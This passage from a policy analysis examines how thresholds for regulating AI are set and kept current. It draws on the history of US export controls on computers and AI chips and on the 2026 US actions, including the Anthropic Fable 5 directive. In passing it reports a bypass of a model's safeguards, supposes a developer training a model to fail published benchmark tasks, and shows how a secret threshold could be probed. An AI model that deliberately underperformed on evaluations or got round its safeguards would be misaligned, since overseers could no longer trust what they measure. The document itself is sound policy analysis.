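They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit proves. The first level matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more private information and makes them less reliant on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice. The proposed safeguards to protect auditors from the companies they examine include public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop a company from seeking out a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry.

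Timing is the hardest problem for an annual audit. An AI company's systems change so often that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues would add continuous monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. OpenAI's record supports this proposal. An auditor who visited every January would have found all of OpenAI's models rated below High for cyber in 2026, and in January 2027 would find a Critical model that had been on sale for four months.

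## Keeping a numerical threshold current: export controls on computers and chips

A threshold can go out of date, just as an audit can. Computers improve so fast that a performance limit in export controls soon covers ordinary machines, and US officials have dealt with this problem since at least the 1990s.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a performance limit for a type of product, and exporters calculate their own products' performance and classify them accordingly. An exporter can usually ship a product below the limit without a licence, unless the buyer or the intended use is prohibited. It must apply for a licence if the product is above the limit, and for some destinations BIS applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it will refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. An exporter that is unsure can ask BIS to classify the product, which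 should take 14 days under the regulations, or to give an advisory opinion on what the rules mean, which should take 30.

Asking is optional, but a mistake can lead to a large fine. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the illegal export of 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million.

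This kind of classification needs much less judgement than deciding whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, because the exporter mostly does arithmetic. The forecasting happens earlier, when officials choose the threshold and must estimate what foreign buyers will soon be able to get anyway. Anyone who persuades officials to change that estimate can change the classification of every product near the threshold at once.

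### The range in which a limit can work

In the mid-1990s the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study to help them choose the limit. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University report, set out a way to test whether the controls still made sense and to identify which limits were viable.

Let A be the performance that foreign buyers can obtain whatever the controls, and N the lowest performance that a sensitive use, such as designing nuclear weapons, requires. A limit T is workable only if

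A ≤ T ≤ N

If T is below A, exporters have to apply for licences to sell machines that their customers can get elsewhere. If T is above N, dangerous users can buy what they need without a licence. Once A exceeds N, no value of T avoids both problems. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 follow-up by the same authors, also lists two conditions that don't depend on the choice of T. Some countries of concern must have the scientific and military skill to pursue the sensitive uses, and the machines must have features that make them controllable.

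Officials measured a computer's theoretical speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. According to GAO, the Stanford study put A at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and forecast that it would reach 7,000 by 1997. Many US national security programs used machines at about 7,000 MTOPS, or at 10,000 and above. In 1995 a limit could therefore still cover both groups, but if the forecast was right, by 1997 it could protect only the uses that needed more than 7,000.

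The government raised the limits in January 1996. Civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while military buyers needed one for machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

The two limits also made self-classification harder. A company can easily calculate its computer's speed, but it may not know whether a Chinese institute does military work, and sometimes only the US government knows. Congress partly returned the decision to the government. Under a law passed for fiscal year 1998, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to countries like China, and the sale could go ahead if the government didn't object within 10 days.

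### Two meanings of "available"

GAO found no empirical evidence or analysis behind the study's conclusion that these computers were uncontrollable. Part of the disagreement was about what "available" meant. The study dealt mainly with American machines, and reasoned that after a model had been on open sale for two years, its maker would lose track of older units as customers replaced them, and some would reach countries of concern. GAO looked for foreign companies that could sell comparable machines. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market, and Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had similar export controls. GAO concluded that Russia and China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

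Both claims could be true, but they support different policies. If foreign companies sell the same machine, an American limit mostly costs American companies sales. If the machines are American and leak, the government could try to track them better. Acting on the leakage forecast can also help make it true, because a higher limit puts more machines on the market, where they can leak. The study described the cost of preventing leaks as intolerable but did not calculate it. It gave only a rough figure for how many units were too many to track, ranging from 200 to several thousand.

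The government knew even less about N. The Stanford team was supposed to assess what countries of concern could do with the computers, but its principal author said the government's data were too poor to do so. The Defense Department did not assess the threat either, because nobody had asked it to. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had already collected relevant information, but the officials raising the limits did not use it.

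The Energy Department finished its own study in June 1998, almost two and a half years after the change. The study found that India and Pakistan might now make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, because their nuclear tests that May had given them data. A new nuclear state could design a simple weapon on a personal computer. On the Stanford figures, A had already overtaken N for these uses by 1995, so no performance limit could have prevented them. N also depended on what else the user had, so a nuclear test could suddenly lower it even if computers stayed the same.

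Customers could also buy a machine below the limit and later add processors without the maker's help, or link many small computers into a cluster. GAO found no evidence that countries of concern had upgraded American machines illegally, but it reported a proposal to classify each machine by the highest performance it could reach. An AI regulator could similarly judge Heron by how it performs with the outside laboratory's better tools, rather than as its developer sells it.

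### A forecast that came too early

The limit for civilian buyers in Russia and China rose to 12,300 MTOPS in 1999, 28,000 in August 2000 and 85,000 in January 2001. In January 2002 President Bush announced an increase to 190,000. This was 27 times the 1996 limit, so the limit had doubled about every 15 months.

Congress had required the President to justify each increase with a report on foreign availability, the potential uses of the computers released from controls, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO found that the July 1999 report covered only the first two. In testimony the following year, GAO said it could not assess the justification because the administration had not clearly defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", and neither term appeared in law or regulation.

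The forecast behind the 2002 increase was specific enough to check. As IT World Canada reported, the administration told Congress in December 2001 that high-performance computers, mainly machines with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, would flood the market early the next year. GAO found in 2002, after the limit had gone up, that this had "not materialized". It also thought the administration had relied too heavily on evidence from computer industry associations, whose members would benefit from a higher limit.

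The administration's other argument, that countries could build something close to a supercomputer by clustering small machines, held up better. Within a few years, clusters made up most of the world's 500 fastest computers. Officials were broadly right that controls on whole computers were losing their effect, but the date they gave for one product was too early.

### Chips designed to fall below the limit

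BIS set a new kind of threshold for AI chips in October 2022. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and it performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992.

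Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which processed data just as fast but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. Because the controls covered only chips that met both conditions, the slower links alone took the A800 below the threshold. The cost test in California's SB 1047 had the same weakness.

The link condition rested on a forecast that slow connections would hold back the training of large models, which needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Slow connections did make training harder, but the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a later Nvidia chip with similarly reduced links. DeepSeek wrote software that made good use of those links.

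In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition and used two measures of processing:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

A data-centre chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. BIS also placed a lighter control on chips just below these limits if their TPP was at least 2,400 and their density at least 1.6, or if their TPP was at least 1,600 and their density at least 3.2.

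The density test stops a manufacturer from avoiding the controls by selling smaller chips. If Nvidia had cut the A800 in half, each half would have had a TPP of only 2,496, and a customer could have bought twice as many. But each half would still have needed a licence, because halving both the processing power and the area would have left the density at 6.0.

Nvidia then made the H20 for China. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under 2,400, and its density is 2.9, under the limit of 3.2 for a chip with that TPP.

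| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Density | Position under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Needs a licence |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Below every limit |
| H200 | 989 | About 15,800 | 19.4 | Needs a licence |

The H20 was slow at processing but could read from its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than Nvidia's much more powerful H100. Memory speed matters a great deal when a model answers questions, because the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory. BIS had set its limits on processing just as companies were starting to improve their models by letting them reason for longer before answering, a task for which the H20 was well suited.

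Nvidia had followed the rule. A precise number lets a company know in advance what it may sell, but it also lets the company's engineers design chips that stay just under it. BIS could have used a vaguer standard, such as "useful for advanced AI", but it would have had to classify chips case by case, and companies would have argued about each one.

### "Is informed" letters

BIS can also act against a single company without changing the public threshold. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce may inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce does not publish these "is informed" letters, but it has sent them fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, often before issuing a broader public rule. For example,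 Nvidia received one covering the A100 and H100 in August 2022, six weeks before the first chip thresholds. In June 2026 the government apparently used the same power to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models.

In an April 2025 letter, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. The letter immediately closed the gap in the 2023 rule. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and orders it could no longer use. The public learned of the requirement because Nvidia had to disclose it to investors.

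Three months later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. The chip was the same as in April, but officials were now relying on a different forecast. The case for the restriction was that China might use H20s in a supercomputer. Officials who favoured sales argued that selling the chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and that blocking sales would let Huawei win the market.

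A letter is useful when an overseer discovers a gap and has no time to write a rule. It works much less well as a long-term arrangement, because other companies cannot learn from it and the public cannot compare it with the evidence. A law could allow such letters but make them expire after, say, 90 days unless the overseer published a replacement rule, which would require it to defend its forecast in public.

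### The H200 and a change of default

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its licensing policy for the H200, a chip with almost seven times the H20's TPP. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters still need a licence for these chips.

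Having learned from the A800 and H20, BIS added memory speed to the test and limited the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. Nvidia therefore cannot design a new chip with a TPP of 20,999 and claim the same treatment. The limits fit existing products closely. AMD's MI325X, which BIS gives as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900.

Before each shipment, an American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must also test a sample of chips that it selects, to check the exporter's figures. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay orders from American customers, and it may ship China no more than half as many units of any chip model as it has shipped for use in the United States.

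BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China, so a Chinese company could find it harder to get a licence for an H200 in Malaysia than for one in Shanghai. Confusion about the controls on overseas subsidiaries led BIS to issue guidance in May 2026. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed that a licence requirement from November 2023 still applied to these subsidiaries.

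Case-by-case review shifts power from whoever sets the threshold to whoever decides the licences. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

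Few of the chips reached them, because Beijing restricted imports by default to reduce China's dependence on American technology. It allowed the first deliveries only in August, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, and by then Chinese chips were taking over the market. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 waited in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

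Some members of Congress want to stop Commerce from moving the limit on its own. In December 2025, senators introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would require Commerce, for 30 months, to refuse licences for chips above the existing limits. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress block large chip sales to China, much as it can block arms sales. A fixed 30-month limit would protect the threshold from lobbying, but at the pace of the 1990s, it would be out of date by a factor of four by the time it expired.

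### The threshold for model weights

In January 2025, BIS extended export thresholds from chips to AI models. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) created a licence requirement for exporting the weights, or parameters, of the most advanced models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so Heron would have been exempt. Developers would have estimated training compute to classify their own models.

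Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that BIS exempted weights anyone could download. This fits the Stanford test, because foreigners can already obtain a published model regardless of export controls. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of published models, but only at other points in the supply chain.

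The rule also addressed two ways of avoiding the threshold. A model that a foreign company trained abroad on controlled American chips could still need a licence. A data centre that BIS had approved under the rule needed permission to train a controlled model outside a list of allied countries. It could fine-tune one there, but only with up to 25 percent as many operations as the original training.

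BIS never enforced the rule. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion.

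A replacement took much longer. Commerce sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS removed the model-weight control on 19 November 2026, as part of a rule on rented computing. The 10^26 threshold had been in the regulations for 22 months, and a developer reading only the regulations during that time would have thought it needed a licence. An overseer can stop applying a threshold without changing the number, and the press release shows that doing so may take little procedure.

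### Chips for rent

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export rules, and it confirmed this view in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a data centre could therefore give a foreign customer remote use of chips that nobody could ship to that customer without a licence. The opinion gave companies certainty, but BIS issued it before anyone trained large AI models in rented data centres, and it stayed in place while chip exports became a major security issue.

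The November 2026 rule adds another numerical limit to narrow the gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China and certain other countries. About 760 H200s reach that total, and at 40 percent of their maximum speed they would need almost four years to train Heron. The limit therefore leaves enough computing power for ordinary business use but not for training a leading model in a reasonable time.

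BIS also anticipated that operators might divide the work between sites, so it adds up the chips in data centres that share work over a network. The licence requirement also applies if an operator starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already provide this much computing to such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The November rule makes an existing presumption harder for chip factories to rebut. A factory that makes certain advanced chips for a designer BIS has not approved must presume that they are controlled data-centre chips. This gives the designer less opportunity to understate what a chip can do. The factory can accept the designer's classification only if it can support it in one of the permitted ways, and the rule reduces the number of those.

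BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. Ten months after Commerce had eased sales of the H200, other parts of the government were setting the threshold. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia expects demand for its newer chips to make up for the loss.

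### Who gained, and which forecasts held

| Forecast | Decision it supported | Who gained | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995: machines of 7,000 MTOPS will be widely available by 1997 | Higher limits in 1996 | US computer makers and their civilian customers in Russia and China | GAO found in 1998 that foreign suppliers were still few and restricted |
| 2001: much faster machines will flood the market in early 2002 | A limit of 190,000 MTOPS | US computer makers | The machines did not arrive on time, but clusters soon spread |
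| 2022: slow links will hold back Chinese AI training | The 600-gigabyte condition | Security agencies briefly, then Nvidia, which sold the A800 | DeepSeek trained V3 on chips with slow links |
| 2025: buyers who can get American chips will stay dependent on them | Licences for the H20 and later the H200 | Nvidia, until Beijing limited imports | Chinese chips took market share anyway |

Neither industry nor the security agencies forecast well. Industry's forecasts came true too early on paper, and officials who wanted tighter controls underestimated how well engineers would work around the controls. The Stanford test treats A as the most that foreign buyers can get, but foreign governments also decide what their companies may buy, and in 2026 Beijing would not let Chinese companies buy all that Washington had offered them.

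Companies complain at once when a limit is too low, because they lose sales. If it is too high, machines leave the country permanently, and GAO took months or years to report that the evidence had been weak. If nobody checks the forecasts, companies' complaints will tend to push the limit up.

An overseer of AI models could avoid some of this guesswork by testing A directly. It could run its capability tests on the best open-weight model every three months, publish the scores, and raise a threshold only when a model that anyone can download has passed it. The updates would have to be frequent because AISI found that open-weight models were only months behind closed ones in cyber ability. The overseer would still have to estimate N, the level at which a model becomes dangerous. If open-weight models had already passed that level, holding Heron back would protect few people, and the money would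 be better spent on defending the networks that those models could attack.

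## Letting the government classify: the United States in 2026

Export thresholds for chips are public, so a manufacturer can calculate whether its chips exceed them. In June 2026 the US government chose to use a classified threshold for AI models and put the head of an intelligence agency in charge of it. Ten days later, seven weeks before the threshold was due, the Commerce Department used an older power against two models already in use.

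### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Much of the order concerns defending government networks, hospitals and banks against hackers. Section 3, which deals with new models, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

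The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, makes this determination after consulting other officials, including the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. The sentence assigning the job is loosely worded and, read strictly, has the director set the threshold without specifying who decides whether a particular model crosses it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes the director does both, and objects that no outside expert could then catch a mistake. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that the public cannot comment on the criteria, as it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard, and that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them.

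The same officials had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The order contains no penalty for refusing. If the NSA told Heron's developer that Heron was covered, the developer could still release it the next day.

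One clause of the order provides that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Another leaves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls, unchanged.

The government already had agreements to evaluate some companies' models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had reached such agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements are also voluntary, but they don't depend on a classification, so CAISI can collect evidence about a model before anyone has decided whether it is dangerous.

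### The framework completed in August

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House then briefed a larger group on 4 August. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists those three companies, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among those that would see the details. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

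Most of what the public knows comes from people familiar with the briefing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes reports that a covered model is one that is closed (its developer keeps the weights), has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents a national security risk. One of Nolan's sources said the government had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees can make only limited use of it.

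Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible. That would make the results more relevant to the product people will use, but it leaves out models like the OpenAI research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. A developer could follow the framework exactly and never show the government such a model.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Companies that publish their weights avoid a month's delay, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Nolan reports that companies working with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model. The exclusion is hard to justify by risk, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. It makes more practical sense, because the open models that worry Washington most come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which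 would be unlikely to volunteer for testing by the NSA. But if open models remain only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, a 30-day review can give defenders little more than a head start.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). The White House had not done so by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share models with other governments.

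The main new development was a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Because the accord covers training, it could apply to research models that the August framework misses.

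The accord gives the government no new power to classify or restrict AI systems. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

### Arguments for and against a secret threshold

Secrecy has some advantages. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below a published limit, and an AI developer could similarly train a model to fail the tasks in a published benchmark. Publishing a detailed cyber benchmark might also show foreign governments which attacks American agencies consider most dangerous or know how to carry out.

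These are good reasons to hide the test questions. They are weaker reasons to hide the pass mark, and they don't apply to the review procedure. A foreign intelligence service would gain little from knowing how long a review can last, who makes the decision or how a developer can object.

Regular participants may also work out the threshold. Suppose it is a success rate between 0 and 100 percent, and a developer can submit versions of a model with known success rates and get a yes or no for each. Each answer can halve the remaining range, so seven answers would locate the threshold to within one percentage point (2^7 = 128). The government can make this harder by accepting only models nearly ready for launch. Even so, a company that releases several models a year will learn far more than a start-up submitting its first.

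The start-up may not have seen the procedure either. Stan notes that the White House mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its August preview, and that the coalition behind the September letter thinks this secrecy entrenches the largest companies. A developer that doesn't know where the threshold is may delay models that are far below it, and such delays hurt small companies most.

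Secrecy also prevents the public from noticing a bad threshold. GAO could criticise the 1996 computer limits because it could compare a known number with the machines on sale. Nobody outside the government can make that comparison when the threshold is secret. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a compromise in which federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess models before the agencies made the final decision. The centres take no money from AI developers, already have secure facilities and would be well placed to catch technical errors. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less able to resist pressure from the department.

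### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. The company gave Fable 5 strong safeguards and released it for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards.

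At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive prohibiting it from giving any foreign national access to either model, including those living in the United States or employed by Anthropic. Anthropic said the letter "did not provide specific details" of the security concern, though officials had told the company that the safeguard bypass led to the decision (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The directive took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. Its older Claude models stayed available.

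Commerce did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security concluded that it was most likely an "is informed" letter, the kind of private notice Commerce had sent to chip exporters, and called its breadth unprecedented. Commerce had generally used such letters to restrict dealings with specific parties, whereas the directive covered everyone who was not American.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic, Amazon and government officials reviewed the report and the evidence. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its American and foreign partners.

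Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the restrictions. In a letter seen by Reuters, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its promises.

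Anthropic also trained a new classifier to screen out the reported technique. The company reports that it blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic made four commitments of its own:

- to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
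- to share information quickly about serious bypasses and misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry

The table sets the executive order beside the directive, using the five parts of a conditional power.

| Part | Executive Order 14409 | Commerce directive of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Cyber capability on a classified benchmark | Unpublished; Lutnick later cited "diversion risks" |
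| Threshold value | Classified | None published |
| Party that classifies | The director of the NSA | The Commerce Department |
| Default during doubt | The developer may release the model | Foreign nationals may not use it without a licence |
| Power that follows | Up to 30 days' access, if the developer agrees | A compulsory export licence |

### What the two sides disagreed about

The government's stated worry, Sobhan reports, was that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries would misuse the models. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to a BIS evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means that a product reaches a user, or is put to a use, that the government has not allowed.

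Anthropic replied that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work that its safeguards had blocked out of caution. It tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

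If Anthropic's results are right, they are a strong argument against restricting Fable over what the Amazon researchers got from it. Under the Stanford test for export controls, a restriction achieves little if foreign buyers can get the same ability elsewhere, and here they could get it from a Chinese company.

But the results don't resolve the government's broader concern. A bypass that reveals little still shows that the safeguards have a gap, and the next one might reveal more. Anthropic writes that probably no model can be made completely resistant to such techniques. It also describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. The directive also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, so Commerce may have been worried about the underlying model all along. That concern would be a forecast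 about future bypasses and users, which tests of one past bypass could not refute.

Such a forecast could apply to almost any powerful model with safeguards. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The argument is persuasive if the standard was that any narrow bypass justifies a recall. Nobody outside the government knows whether that was the standard, because officials did not publish one, and the classified threshold in the executive order was not due for another 50 days.

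Beyond that, outsiders could confirm only that Anthropic had shut the models off and what Lutnick had said publicly. They had no access to the directive or the evaluation of diversion risk. Anthropic named the models it had compared, but its account leaves out the data behind its conclusions. The company also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, one part of the Commerce Department thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate on 12 June. But the claim comes from Anthropic, which had a large interest in the answer because it had filed confidentially to list its shares that month and wanted its best products back on sale.

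The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it issued the directive. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. According to Kahn, some observers therefore saw the directive as punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited it by describing its own product as too dangerous for general release. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which account is right. The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against the idea that it acted only out of hostility to Anthropic.

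### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 widely available on 26 June. After it showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities, officials asked it to start with a small group of partners. OpenAI did so and told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the process was not quite what OpenAI considered optimal. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an Axios report that the administration gave the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July.

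The delay was only 12 days, well within the 30 in the executive order, but the order describes a review before a model goes to trusted partners. OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6, and the government was holding up the later release to everyone else, for which the order sets no waiting period. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues the case showed that nobody had defined when the review period starts, what justifies extending it, or what happens when it ends. It proposes that a developer be free to release the model after a fixed period unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.

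That default would work reasonably well for a model that runs on its developer's own computers. As the Fable case showed, the developer can switch such a model off within hours if the government later finds a problem.

### Whether this is licensing

Critics with very different politics have called the arrangement a licensing regime. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes it as "a licensing system in disguise". Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article, makes the same charge for the progressive Center for American Progress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview that the order had created an involuntary system of preapproval. All three, however, rely on the same two cases.

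For 18 days, Commerce required a licence to give foreigners access to Fable and Mythos, until Lutnick announced that "a license is no longer required". The order's clause about licensing only prevents anyone from reading Section 3 as authority for a licensing requirement, and Commerce was apparently using an export law from 2018. The requirement therefore didn't contradict the wording of the clause, though Conner calls it a stark contradiction. A developer who had read the clause as a promise not to require licences would still have been misled.

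The GPT-5.6 case is less clear because OpenAI agreed to a request. Conner is confident that the company had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible but hard to prove. OpenAI had been cooperating with government testers since 2024 and might have accepted a short delay anyway.

A simple calculation shows how a voluntary review can become hard to refuse. Let R be the cost of the review to the developer, S the cost of a shutdown after launch, and q the chance of a shutdown if the developer skips the review. If taking part removes that risk, the developer should volunteer whenever

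q × S > R

In the earlier example, a 90-day delay cost Heron's developer $50 million. At that rate, a 30-day review would cost about $17 million. If a shutdown would cost $100 million, the developer should volunteer for the review once it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above about 17 percent. The government can therefore get developers to volunteer without making the review compulsory if it makes a shutdown seem likely enough, and one well-known example may be sufficient.

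A government that restricts models after reviewing them gives developers less reason to volunteer, which would undermine the scheme. According to the Cato Institute, Anthropic said that it had tested its model with government officials and been assured that it was safe. By the same calculation as before, if a review only halves the chance of a shutdown, Heron's developer should volunteer only when that chance is above about 33 percent.

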